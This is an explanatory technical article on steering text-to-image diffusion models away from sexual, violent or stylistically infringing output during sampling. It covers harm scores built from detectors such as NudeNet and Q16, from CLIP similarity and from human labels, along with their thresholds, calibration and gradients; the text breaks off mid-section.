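# Steering diffusion models away from harmful output with classifier and embedding-based harm scores

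## How a diffusion model makes an image, and where safety guidance enters

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many small steps. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and many other text-to-image systems work this way. Their developers train them on very large collections of captioned images from the web. Those collections include sexual and violent material, so the models can produce such material too, sometimes when the prompt does not openly ask for it.

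Safety guidance reduces harmful output without retraining the model. Because the image takes shape gradually, software can check it partway through, estimate how harmful the finished picture will look, and adjust the remaining steps. The estimate is a harm score, a number that rises as a sample looks more harmful. A differentiable model, such as a nudity detector, computes the score. "Differentiable" means that the software can also compute the score's gradient, which is the direction of change in the input that raises the score fastest. Changing the input in the opposite direction lowers the score. "Guidance" more generally means any change during sampling that pushes the output towards or away from some property, harmful or not.

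### Adding noise and removing it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version of the method on which much later work builds. One half of it involves no learning. Take a training image, x_0, add a little Gaussian noise, and repeat until almost nothing of the picture survives. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, and the variance of the added noise, β_t, grew from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. There is a shortcut to any step along the way:

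x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_t is the noisy sample at step t, and ε is standard Gaussian noise the same size as the image. ᾱ_t ("alpha-bar") is the product of the factors (1−β) up to step t, so it falls from almost 1 to almost 0. On this schedule, the weight on the picture, √ᾱ_t, is about 0.95 at step 100, 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at step 1,000.

The other half is a neural network that learns to remove the noise. During training, it receives a noisy sample and the step number and predicts the noise, and its parameters are adjusted to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. Generation runs the steps in reverse, from t = 1,000 down to 0. The sampler (the program that runs the steps) starts with pure noise. At each step, it subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a small amount of fresh noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025)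 describes generation as gradually refining coarse structures into fine ones.

Sampling is slow when it takes a thousand network evaluations in sequence. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) report in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* that generating 50,000 tiny images takes around 20 hours on one graphics card. They noticed that the training objective depends only on how noisy x_t is relative to x_0, and not on the path between successive steps, so a sampler can skip most of the steps and still use the same trained network. Their sampler, DDIM, predicts the finished image at each step, then adds back enough noise to match the next, lower noise level. It ran 10 to 50 times faster than the original procedure. In its standard form it adds no fresh randomness, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same image.

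Fifty steps is a common setting. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran most of their safety experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 50 DDIM steps. For newer models they kept the default settings of 28 steps for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, 20 for PixArt-α and 4 for LCM, a model built for speed. Some of the newer models use flow matching, a related training method in which the network learns a velocity field that carries noise to images. According to Shirvani's *Image Generation Models* (2026), flow matching produces high-quality images in fewer steps. The step count matters for safety guidance because each step is one opportunity to make a correction.

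### The clean estimate

A nudity detector trained on ordinary photographs is of little use on a noisy sample, which looks like television static for much of the process. The usual way round this is to rearrange the noising formula and solve it for the picture:

x̂0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε) / √ᾱ_t

The clean estimate, x̂0, is a one-step prediction of the finished image from the current noisy sample, x_t. To compute it, the sampler multiplies the noise ε by its weight at that step, √(1−ᾱ_t), subtracts the product from x_t, and divides the result by the weight on the picture, √ᾱ_t. The true noise is unknown during generation, so ε now stands for the network's prediction of it. The estimate takes little extra computation because the sampler needs the noise prediction anyway.

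Na and colleagues derive the clean estimate from Tweedie's formula, a statistical result under which the estimate approximates the average of all the finished images that could lie behind the current noisy sample. Early in generation that average spans many different pictures, so it tends to look blurred. Dividing by √ᾱ_t also magnifies errors in the predicted noise. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, these errors are about 3.4 times as large in the clean estimate at step 500, but only a third as large at step 100, near the end of generation. Methods that steer by the estimate are therefore limited because it becomes reliable only as less of the image can still change.

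### The latent space and the prompt embedding

Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a smaller, compressed array called a latent, rather than on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an encoder that compresses an image into a latent and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. The decoder runs only once, after the last denoising step. With a compression factor of 8 per side, one of several they tried, a 512-by-512 image becomes a 64-by-64 grid, and each denoising step takes far less computation.

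In a latent model, the "noisy sample" is a noisy latent, and the clean estimate is also a latent. A harm score that takes pixels as input requires decoding the latent first, and its gradient has to pass back through the decoder.

A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment, which together form the prompt embedding, written c. The denoising network uses these vectors through cross-attention layers. At each location in the latent, a cross-attention layer computes how relevant each text vector is to that location and mixes the vectors in those proportions. This happens at every step, so the noise prediction depends on the noisy sample, the prompt embedding and the step number. A safety method can change the sample, the embedding or both without changing the network's weights.

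### Classifier-free guidance

Developers steered diffusion models for image quality before they steered them for safety. In classifier guidance (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021), the sampler adds the gradient of a separate image classifier to each step, so that an image meant to show a malamute moves towards whatever the classifier recognises as a malamute. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) raised two objections to this method. The classifier has to work on noisy images, so an off-the-shelf one is generally unsuitable. Following a classifier's gradient also resembles an adversarial attack, in which small changes to an image fool the classifier without improving the image. Both objections apply equally when the classifier is a harm detector.

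Their alternative needs no classifier. During training they randomly withheld the condition (for a text-to-image model, the prompt), so that one network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. At sampling time they combined the two predictions:

ε̃ = (1+w) · ε(x_t, c) − w · ε(x_t)

Here ε(x_t, c) is the noise prediction with the prompt, ε(x_t) is the prediction without it, and w sets the strength. At w = 0 the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Larger values amplify the difference the prompt makes, so images match the prompt more closely but vary less. Stable Diffusion software usually uses a scale equal to 1 + w instead, so the common setting of 7.5, which Na and colleagues used, corresponds to w = 6.5.

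Classifier-free guidance spread quickly. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook account, lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among its adopters and reports significantly higher image quality than with classifier guidance. Classifier-free guidance also made negative prompting possible, which is the simplest form of safety guidance. Negative prompting adds a description of unwanted content to ε(x_t), which otherwise has no prompt, so that the sampler pushes away from that description.

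### CLIP

Many harm scores and prompt embeddings come from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, that output vectors in the same space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its training on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The training is contrastive, meaning it pulls the vectors of a matching image and caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

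CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between an image's vector u and a text's vector v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is higher when the text fits the image better. Anyone who can describe a kind of harm in words can therefore build a rough harm score for it without labelled pictures or new training. Both networks are differentiable, so the score has a gradient.

CLIP can have two roles in the same system. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder to produce the prompt embedding, whatever safety method is in place. A developer may also use CLIP's text and image encoders together to score images. The prompt embedding keeps a vector for every token of the prompt, while CLIP similarity uses one summary vector for the whole text.

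### What safety guidance tries to compute

It is easy to make an image generator safe if it need not be useful: it can return a grey square. The aim has to include the prompt. Na and colleagues express it with a variable o that equals 1 when an image is safe and 0 when it is not. An ordinary text-to-image model draws images from q(x_0 | c), the distribution of images given the prompt embedding. A safe one should draw from

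q(x_0 | c, o = 1)

which is the distribution of images that fit the prompt and are also safe. The formula leaves open what counts as safe. That judgement comes from whoever supplies the harm score, and Na and colleagues point out that it varies with culture, context and the individual.

To sample from this distribution, the sampler needs to know at each step which way to move the noisy sample. The direction is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to x_t, and Bayes' rule splits it in two. The rule gives

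q(x_t | c, o=1) = q(x_t | c) · q(o=1 | x_t, c) / q(o=1 | c)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The denominator does not depend on x_t, so it vanishes from the gradient, which leaves

∇ log q(x_t | c, o=1) = ∇ log q(x_t | c) + ∇ log q(o=1 | x_t, c)

A trained diffusion model already provides the prompt term, ∇ log q(x_t | c), at every step. Ho and Salimans explain that the model's predicted noise approximates this gradient multiplied by −√(1−ᾱ_t). The safety term, ∇ log q(o=1 | x_t, c), is new. It points in the direction that most increases the log-probability that the final image will be safe, given the current noisy sample.

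A two-dimensional example from Na and colleagues shows how the terms combine. The "images" are points on a plane, and the prompt produces points scattered around (1, 0) with a variance of 1 in each direction. The probability of being safe is highest at (1, 2) and falls off around it in the same bell shape. The prompt term pulls every point towards (1, 0), and the safety term pulls it towards (1, 2). The correct distribution is centred halfway between them, at (1, 1), with half the original variance. Guidance that moved all the points to (1, 2) would score better on safety, but it would be wrong because it would ignore the prompt.

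Real prompts can conflict much more strongly with safety guidance. If someone explicitly asks for a violent scene, few images that fit the request are safe, and the prompt term keeps pulling the image back towards violence after each safety correction. Classifier-free guidance strengthens that pull.

The safety term is not directly available. A developer could train a classifier to predict safety from noisy samples, but it would have to cover every noise level and a wide range of prompts, which Na and colleagues consider too resource-intensive. Practical methods approximate the term instead. Most apply an existing harm score to the clean estimate and replace the safety term with the negative gradient of that score.

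### Other places to intervene

Developers can also intervene before or after sampling, or change the model itself. A prompt filter rejects requests based on their text, but carefully crafted wording can get past it. An output filter checks the finished image and can withhold it but not repair it. Retraining changes the model's weights so that it no longer produces the unwanted content, but this requires curated data and computing time and may weaken the model's other abilities. Steering during sampling leaves the weights unchanged and is meant to produce an acceptable image instead of a refusal. It can be combined with any of the other methods.

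### How researchers measure the result

The defence success rate is the share of outputs from harmful prompts that a judge, usually another detector or a large multimodal model, rates safe. The attack success rate is the share rated unsafe. Without protection, the defence success rate can be very low. Na and colleagues tested unguided models on the violence prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts written to defeat safety measures, and found rates of 0.12 for Stable Diffusion 3, 0.11 for FLUX and 0.04 for SDXL.

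Prior preservation measures how close guided images stay to the unguided images from the same starting noise. It equals 1 minus LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the features a neural network extracts from two images. A value of 1 means guidance changed nothing. Some drop in this score is unavoidable on harmful prompts because the unguided image needs to change.

FID measures the distance between two sets of images, again using network features, and lower scores are better. Researchers usually use it to compare generated images with real photographs and check whether a safety method has damaged ordinary output. In Na and colleagues' tests, unguided Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored 23.22 on everyday captions from the COCO photograph collection, a baseline for the guided versions.

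### The order of work

A developer building safety guidance first chooses the harm score, because all the later steps depend on its form. For example, a detector that works on pixels requires the decoder, and a threshold is meaningless unless the score's scale is known. The developer then finds a way to get a usable gradient from an unfinished sample, chooses what the gradient will change (the target), and sets a schedule for when corrections apply and how strong they are. The last step is to test the guidance on both harmless and harmful prompts.

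## Choosing a harm score

Guidance corrects only the harms that its score detects. If the score comes from a nudity detector, a scene of torture scores zero and reaches the user unaltered. Most published scores come from an existing detector, from CLIP's comparison of the image with a text, or from a small classifier trained on human labels. A few methods use the distance to stored unsafe images.

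### Detector confidence

NudeNet is an open-source detector that draws boxes around body parts in an image. Each box has a label, such as "female breast exposed", and a confidence between 0 and 1. To score nudity, Na and colleagues add up the confidences of the boxes that carry a nudity label:

h(x) = Σ confidence(b), summed over the nudity boxes b in image x

(They use the negative of this sum and call it a safety function.) An image with no such boxes scores 0, and an image with two boxes, at 0.9 and 0.7, scores 1.6. The score therefore has no fixed maximum and is not a probability.

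A detector scores the image itself, regardless of how the prompt is worded. Na and colleagues partly credit NudeNet for their strong results on prompts written to evade safety measures. However, this approach only works if a detector for the harm already exists. Detectors also miss anything outside their labels, such as blood or weapons in NudeNet's case.

The choice of labels matters even when a harm score covers only nudity. Na and colleagues count exposed female breasts, female genitalia, male genitalia and anuses when they judge their finished images. Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, also count buttocks, which NudeNet found in 4.8% of their unguided images. They would therefore classify an image that shows only bare buttocks as unsafe, while Na and colleagues would classify it as safe.

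A detector's training data can also limit its usefulness. According to *UnsafeBench* (2024), a benchmark for image safety classifiers, NudeNet was trained on real-world images, as were most such classifiers, and it was unclear how well they would work on AI-generated ones. Published accuracy figures do not resolve this uncertainty, because they can vary considerably between tests. ShieldGemma-2's developers reported that the safety classifier had an F1 score of 64.2% on the benchmark's sexual category. (F1 combines the share of harmful images found with the share of flags that are correct.) *KidsNanny* (2026) reports 76.68% for the same classifier and category, and suggests that the threshold, the prompt template or the selection of test images may explain the difference. A developer should therefore test a candidate detector on images from the generator it will guide.

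### CLIP similarity to a description

Many harms have no ready-made detector. For violence, Na and colleagues use the CLIP similarity between the image and the text "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror", which they assembled from keywords that earlier researchers used to generate unsafe images. CLIP turns the whole text into a single vector, so the score does not test for each of the four terms separately. An image with a gun but no blood may match the text only partly, while a harmless film poster may match it fairly well. The text does not mention strangling or arson, so the score detects them only if CLIP places such images near the text's vector.

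An artist's style needs a different construction, because any painting in that style also resembles paintings in general. Na and colleagues subtract one similarity from another:

h(x) = cos(x, artist's name) − cos(x, "art")

Here cos(x, ·) is the CLIP similarity between the image and a text. A Rembrandt-like portrait and a Van Gogh-like landscape both match "art", but only the landscape should match "Van Gogh" well. The subtraction removes from the score much of what the two paintings have in common. Without it, the easiest way to lower the score might be to stop producing a painting.

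The same approach can target gender bias, which is harmful across a set of images but not in a single one. Na and colleagues penalise the squared difference between an image's similarity to "a photo of male nurse" and its similarity to "a photo of female nurse". Unguided Stable Diffusion produced no men in 250 pictures of nurses, and the strongest setting produced 117. For farmers, the number of men fell from 246 to 152. However, the score pushes each image towards an ambiguous gender rather than balancing the whole set, and image quality fell at the higher strengths.

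Q16 is a classifier built on CLIP that covers violence and other disturbing material as well as nudity. It compares an image's vector with a few stored text vectors, one for safe content and the others for unsafe content. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) describes how Q16's developers tuned those vectors on SMID, a collection of images that people had annotated for moral content. A developer who uses Q16 therefore adopts the SMID annotators' judgement of what is "inappropriate".

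### Scores learned from human labels

Some unwanted content has neither a detector nor a good description. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023) showed in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* that a few minutes of labelling can be enough to build a score. A person marks generated images as acceptable or unwanted. A small network then learns to estimate r(x), the probability that image x is acceptable, and the harm score is 1 − r(x). For three of their five tasks, they started from ResNet18, an image classifier pretrained on a large photograph collection, replaced its last layer and retrained the whole network. For the simplest task, they trained a classifier on noisy samples instead.

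Yoon and colleagues used the labels differently depending on how common the unwanted images were. Stock-photo watermarks appeared in 11.4% of generated church images, so acceptable images far outnumbered unwanted ones. They trained five networks, each on all the unwanted images and a different random sample of equally many acceptable ones, and multiplied the five outputs. The product is high only if all five networks rate the image acceptable. Guiding with the product left watermarks in 1.4% of images, compared with 3.0% for a single network trained this way and 3.8% for a single network trained on all the labels at once.

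Pictures of tench, a fish, had the opposite problem, with 68.6% including a human face because anglers often pose with their catch. Yoon and colleagues trained a network on 20 labelled images, guided the generator with it, then labelled 20 of the guided images and retrained. Over three rounds, the share with faces fell to 17.8%, then 7.5%, then 2.2%. Labelling all 60 images before any guidance reduced the share only to 6.8%, presumably because the later rounds include images that earlier guidance failed to fix.

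The table gives their best results, which also use extra refinement at each denoising step.

| Unwanted content | Before | After | Unwanted images used in training | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7s with a crossbar | 11.9% | 0.42% | 10 | under 2 minutes |
| Watermarks on churches | 11.4% | 0.76% | 30 | about 3 minutes |
| Human faces in tench pictures | 68.6% | 1.0% | 30 | up to 3 minutes |
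| Visibly "broken" bedrooms | 12.6% | 1.36% | 100 | about 15 minutes |
| Stray text in Stable Diffusion images | 23.7% | 1.24% | 100 | up to 5 minutes |

These are large reductions for very little work, but none of the targets is violent or sexual. Yoon and colleagues did the labelling themselves and chose targets with clear criteria. People disagree much more about what counts as violence than about whether a 7 has a crossbar. The Stable Diffusion test also used only one prompt, "A photo of a human", so it doesn't show how well the score would work on the range of requests a public service receives. Checking the results took thousands of labels, far more than training did.

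### Why thresholds do not carry over

Most guidance methods apply a correction only when the harm score exceeds a threshold. Few harm scores behave like probabilities, so the threshold usually can't be read as one.

CLIP similarity can in theory range from −1 to 1, but in practice it occupies a narrow band. *CLIPScore* (2021), which introduced the similarity as a measure of caption quality, reports values from about 0 to 0.4, none negative. The paper multiplies the similarity by 2.5 to spread it over a more natural range, and warns that this factor suits only the CLIP version it used. Papers differ on whether to rescale, so the same quality of match can appear as about 0.3 or about 0.75, as *Faster Diffusion* (2023) points out. Na and colleagues use a third convention and report 31.96 for unguided Stable Diffusion on everyday captions, while Carvajal Reyes and colleagues report 0.32 for the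 same model on similar captions.

If an image that fits its own caption scores only about 0.32, 0.23 is a substantial match. Small changes in the threshold also have large effects. When Na and colleagues guided the FLUX model away from violence, lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.16 raised the defence success rate from 0.28 to 0.70.

The invented scores below show what happens when a developer moves a threshold from one kind of score to another.

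| Image | Summed detector confidence | CLIP similarity to "nudity" | Learned probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit nude, three boxes | 2.10 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Beach scene, one doubtful box | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Bowl of fruit | 0 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

A threshold of 0.23 works well for CLIP, where it selects only the nude, but with either of the other scores it also selects the beach scene. A threshold of 0.5 suits those two scores, but with CLIP it would never trigger a correction. At 0.10, CLIP guidance would correct the fruit image for nudity it doesn't contain.

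Na and colleagues' thresholds vary just as much. They used 0.01 to 0.80 for nudity, 0.05 or 0.16 to 0.20 for violence, and, for artists' styles, 0 for Van Gogh and −0.07 for the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan. Zero is the natural boundary for a contrast score because the image then matches the artist's name and "art" equally well. At −0.07, correction starts while the image is still closer to "art". McKernan's threshold may be lower because CLIP has a weaker association with a less famous name.

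A change of formula moves the threshold too, even if the ranking of images hardly changes. Safe Data Guidance (SDG) treats its safety function as a probability and takes the logarithm, so it cannot use a contrast score that goes below zero. Na and colleagues therefore replaced the contrast with a ratio:

g(x) = (cos(x, "art") + 1) / (cos(x, "art") + cos(x, artist's name) + 2)

On the new scale, the thresholds became 0.5 for Van Gogh and 0.485 for McKernan. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.27 to "art" and 0.20 to McKernan's name. Its contrast score is −0.07, and its new harm score, 1 − g, is 1.20/2.47, or about 0.486. The negative contrast threshold for McKernan and the new threshold of 0.485 mark almost the same boundary.

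Even a score that looks like a probability needs to be checked for calibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the images that score 0.8 are harmful. Yoon and colleagues used their first-round tench network as a plain filter, keeping only images with at least a 0.8 estimated probability of being acceptable. If the network had been calibrated, at most 20% of those images would have contained faces, but 29.8% did. One likely reason is that the network was trained on equal numbers of good and bad images, while the generator produced about twice as many bad images as good ones. Guidance with the same network did better than the filter, leaving faces in 17.8% of images. A miscalibrated score can therefore still be useful for guidance, even though a filter threshold based on it is unreliable.

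The safest way to set a threshold is to score a few hundred harmless and harmful images from the generator itself and choose a value that separates the two groups. The developer has to repeat this whenever the detector, CLIP version, text or formula changes.

### NudeNet and Q16 as judges

Researchers also use NudeNet and Q16 to judge finished images, but with different settings. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a NudeNet box only if its confidence is at least 0.6. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.2. The lower cut-off flags more images, so detection rates from the two studies are not comparable.

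A more serious problem arises when the same detector guides the sampler and evaluates the result. Guidance may lower the detector's score without removing the nudity. Na and colleagues use NudeNet for both, so they repeated the evaluation with a separate classifier from Falcons.ai. Some results changed, but their method, Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), still had the highest defence success rates at comparable levels of prior preservation. For violence, they compared their usual evaluator, the multimodal model GPT-4o, with Q16 and found a correlation of 0.943. They computed it across models and settings, so it shows that the two evaluators rank methods similarly, but not that they agree on individual images.

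Both classifiers also miss some kinds of harm. Xue and colleagues flag an image if either NudeNet or Q16 does. They flagged only 2.9% of FLUX.1 Dev's images on prompts about economic harm, compared with 28.1% on prompts about physical harm. They caution that low rates in unusual categories may reflect gaps in the classifiers' coverage rather than safe behaviour by the model.

### The SFW sampler: one method, three concept lists

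Carvajal Reyes and colleagues tested directly how the wording of a CLIP score affects the outcome. Their "safe-for-work" (SFW) sampler computes the CLIP similarity between the clean estimate and one or more unwanted concepts, and corrects the clean estimate when the similarity reaches a threshold. They compared three versions:

- a single concept, "violence and nudity"
- a list of terms from the safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion
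- four separate concepts: "violence", "nudity", "NSFW" and "harmful"

With several concepts, the sampler needs a rule for combining their scores. Averaging them can hide a strong match. If an image scores 0.28 for "nudity" and about 0.16 for each of the other three concepts, the average is 0.19, which is below a threshold of 0.23. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues got better results by using only the concept with the highest similarity, chosen again at each step.

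All three versions used a threshold of 0.23 and a guidance strength of 75. Carvajal Reyes (2024) chose these values by eye in *Safe Sampling for Score Based Models*, the thesis behind the paper, after comparing sample images at thresholds from 0.23 to 0.26 and strengths from 10 to 125. The prompts came from I2P, a collection of user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images even though many contain no explicit words. Using only prompts tagged as sexual, violent or harassing gave about 16,000 images per setting. The comparison also included ESD, a method that retrains Stable Diffusion to remove a concept.

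| | No guidance | "Violence and nudity" | Filter terms | Four concepts | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet detections | 15.9% | 8.5% | 6.6% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Q16 detections | 30.8% | 26.6% | 35.9% | 27.9% | 26.3% |
| Change in aesthetic score, I2P prompts | – | −0.340 | −0.391 | −0.402 | −0.020 |
| Change in aesthetic score, everyday captions | – | −0.007 | −0.128 | −0.075 | −0.135 |

The four-concept version cut nudity detections to a third. Its rate was 5.3%, higher than ESD's 4.0% in the same table, although Carvajal Reyes and colleagues describe it as the lowest of all the models they tested. ESD also had the lowest Q16 rate, by a small margin. The sampler's advantage is on everyday captions, where the single-concept version left the aesthetic score almost unchanged and ESD lowered it by 0.135. On I2P prompts, the sampler lowered the aesthetic score much more than ESD did. The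 researchers suspect that the aesthetic model scores explicit images higher, in which case some of that drop comes from removing them.

The exact settings behind the best result are uncertain, because Carvajal Reyes's thesis gives identical figures for a version with five concepts, including "explicit", and a strength of 100. For the sexual prompts alone, the thesis reports that overall detections fell from 24.7% to 10.3%, but detections of male genitalia rose slightly, from 1.01% to 1.04%. With the single concept, they rose to 1.28%. These numbers are small, but they suggest that CLIP's representation of "nudity" may correspond mainly to female bodies. The method also worked poorly when nudity was the main subject of the picture and better when it was one element among several.

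Guidance with the list of filter terms reduced nudity but, surprisingly, raised Q16 detections of disturbing content from 30.8% to 35.9%. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues note that the terms concern only sexual content, and suggest that guidance may have lowered image quality in a way that made the results look disturbing. Quality alone cannot explain the rise, because the four-concept version lowered the aesthetic score just as much, yet its Q16 rate fell. This may be because its list includes "violence" and "harmful", which could counteract any disturbing content that the corrections introduce.

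Another problem with the filter terms comes from their original purpose. Fifteen of the 18 terms are sexual, and the other three describe young children. In Stable Diffusion's filter, a match with one of those three only makes the filter stricter about the sexual terms. The sampler treats all 18 alike, so an innocent picture of a child could trigger a correction even if it matches no sexual term. That may be one reason this version damaged everyday images more than the other two versions did.

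### Checking a concept list before use

The developer should first write down the harms the guidance is meant to prevent and check that each has at least one term. A list of terms taken from elsewhere needs particular care because the terms may depend on rules that did not come with it.

It then helps to test each term separately by scoring a labelled set of images against it. The set should include harmful images from every category and harmless images that resemble them, such as beach photographs, medical illustrations and pictures of children. If the harmless images score as highly as the harmful ones on a term, the developer should remove or reword that term. Recording the highest-scoring term for each image will show whether one term produces most of the top scores.

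Guidance itself caused the rise in Q16 detections, so scoring existing images would not have revealed it. The developer also needs to generate trial images with and without guidance, using the same prompts and starting noise, and check both sets with a classifier that covers harms outside the list. For a list of sexual terms, that means using Q16 or a similar tool as well as NudeNet.

### What "differentiable" requires in practice

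Guidance needs a gradient, so every operation between the image and the score must be differentiable. This rules out some otherwise good judges, such as GPT-4o, which returns a written yes or no that has no gradient.

Off-the-shelf detectors usually need some rebuilding before they can guide the sampler. To run NudeNet as a judge, Xue and colleagues' software converts the image to a standard picture format, reverses the order of the colour channels and enlarges the image so that its shorter side is 800 pixels. It then runs the network in ONNX Runtime, a program for using trained networks, and keeps the boxes above the confidence cut-off. This is fine for judging, but it gives the sampler no gradient. Converting to a picture format rounds the pixel values and disconnects them from the calculation that produced them, and ONNX Runtime in this mode only computes outputs. To guide with the detector,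 a developer has to load the network into a framework that tracks gradients, such as PyTorch, and rewrite the resizing and colour steps there. Mistakes in the rewritten code are easy to miss. For example, if it swaps red and blue, the detector still returns plausible confidences.

Box selection causes a different problem because the decision to keep or discard a box has no gradient. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, then discards duplicates and those with low confidence. Only the confidences of the surviving boxes contribute a gradient. With a cut-off of 0.6, a box at 0.61 adds 0.61 to the score, while a box at 0.59 adds nothing to the score or its gradient. If no box survives, the gradient is zero everywhere, even if the detector gave some discarded boxes moderate confidence. A lower cut-off, or a sum of the raw confidences before selection, gives the sampler an earlier signal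 but causes more false alarms.

Q16 presents a similar choice. In the version that Xue and colleagues describe, it multiplies each similarity by 100, converts the results into probabilities with a softmax, and reports the text with the highest probability. The final choice has no gradient, but the probabilities do, so a developer can use the probability of the unsafe texts as a harm score. The factor of 100 makes this score change sharply with small differences in similarity. With one safe and one unsafe text, similarities of 0.22 to the safe text and 0.24 to the unsafe one give a probability of harm of 0.88. If the gap grows to 0.10, the probability exceeds 0.9999 and the gradient almost disappears, even though such an image needs more correction. A developer can avoid this by using the difference between the similarities, or the logarithm of the probability that the image is safe.

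A simple test catches most of these errors. The developer takes a finished harmful image, moves it a small distance against the rebuilt detector's gradient, and scores it again with the original detector. If the score does not fall, the rebuilt detector is not computing the same thing as the original.

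## Getting a gradient from an unfinished sample

*Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Bansal, Chu and colleagues, 2023) reports that an off-the-shelf detector fails to give meaningful guidance when it receives noisy samples. A developer can either train a classifier on noisy samples or estimate the clean sample and give that estimate to an ordinary detector.

### Training a classifier on noisy samples

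Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained their own classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added noise to the photographs at every level the diffusion model uses, and gave the classifier the step number along with the noisy image. During sampling, the classifier's gradient changes the noise prediction:

ε̂ = ε(x_t) − s · √(1−ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

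Here p(y | x_t) is the classifier's probability that the noisy sample belongs to class y, the gradient is taken with respect to x_t, and s is the guidance strength. If y is the class "safe", the formula adds the safety term to the model's ordinary prediction.

Bayes' rule implies a strength of 1, but in practice this was too weak. With a generator that had no class labels, the classifier gave the finished samples a probability of around 50% for the intended class, yet the images did not look like that class. FID was 33.0, worse than the 26.2 without guidance. At a strength of 10, the probabilities rose to nearly 100%, the images looked right and FID fell to 12.0. However, the images were less varied. Recall, which measures how much of the range of real images the generator covers, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. Multiplying the gradient by a strength s has the same effect as raising the classifier's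 probability to the power s. An image with a probability of 0.9 counts 1.5 times as much as one with 0.6 at s = 1, and about 58 times as much at s = 10.

Training on noise also makes a classifier's output smoother. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proves that averaging a score between 0 and C over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ limits its slope to C·√(2/π)/σ. For a score between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.92 when σ is 0.87 and about 8 when σ is 0.1. A gentle slope keeps tiny changes in the input from changing the score much. This protection is strongest early in generation and weakens as the noise disappears.

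The drawback is that the guiding model must be trained on noisy images. Bansal and colleagues point out that an earlier team had to retrain CLIP from scratch this way before using it for guidance. A safety classifier would also need new labels and new training for each additional harm.

### Scoring the clean estimate

Bansal and colleagues found that the clean estimate, although imperfect, is close enough to a normal picture for an ordinary network to give useful feedback. Other researchers had already computed guidance from such estimates, but showed results only for simpler tasks such as reversing blur. Bansal and colleagues' method, Universal Guidance, works with object detectors, face recognition, image segmentation and CLIP. In Stable Diffusion, one step runs as follows:

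1. The denoiser predicts the noise in the noisy latent.
2. The sampler computes the clean estimate, and the decoder turns it into an image.
3. The scoring network computes a loss, which for safety guidance is the harm score or a function of it.
4. The software computes the loss's gradient with respect to the noisy latent, working back through the scoring network, the decoder and the denoiser.
5. The sampler adds a multiple of that gradient to the noise prediction and takes its usual step.

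Na and colleagues show which assumptions this procedure needs when the aim is safety. They start from q(o=1 | x_t, c), the probability that the final image will be safe given the noisy sample and the prompt embedding. Many finished images could lie behind the same noisy sample, so the probability is an average over all of them:

q(o=1 | x_t, c) = E[ q(o=1 | x_0, x_t, c) ]

E means the average over finished images x_0, each weighted by how likely it is given x_t and c. With four assumptions, a sampler can compute this expression.

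**Safety depends only on the finished image.** Under this assumption, the noisy sample and the prompt add no information about safety once x_0 is known, so the term inside the average becomes q(o=1 | x_0). The assumption is plausible for nudity but less so for harms that depend on context, such as a false caption on an otherwise harmless portrait.

The safety function g is proportional to the probability that x_0 is safe, so the average becomes E[g(x_0)]. Taking the gradient of the logarithm removes the constant of proportionality. If the harm score h is a true probability, g is 1 − h.

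The average score of the possible finished images, E[g(x_0)], is close to the score of their average, g(E[x_0]). The sampler therefore uses the second value, which requires scoring one average image instead of thousands of possible ones.

Tweedie's formula gives the average finished image exactly if the noise prediction is exact. The sampler assumes the denoiser's prediction is accurate and puts it into the formula to get the clean estimate, x̂0.

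The result is

∇ log q(o=1 | x_t, c) ≈ ∇ log g(x̂0)

Safe Data Guidance (SDG) uses this gradient to correct the noisy sample. Other methods apply a similar gradient to the clean estimate or the prompt embedding.

A score can rank every image correctly and still violate the assumption of proportionality. Na and colleagues tested this on their two-dimensional example, in which the correct safety function falls off with the square of the distance from the safest point. They replaced the square with the fourth power, which leaves the ranking unchanged but distorts the gradient. The gradient is eight times as strong as it should be at the prompt's centre, and at most half as strong as it should be within half a unit of the safest point. With this function, SDG's samples moved noticeably further from the correct distribution. There is no particular reason to expect CLIP similarity to satisfy the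 proportionality assumption either.

### Why early steps are the least reliable

Replacing the average score with the score of the average introduces an error. Na and colleagues give an upper limit for it:

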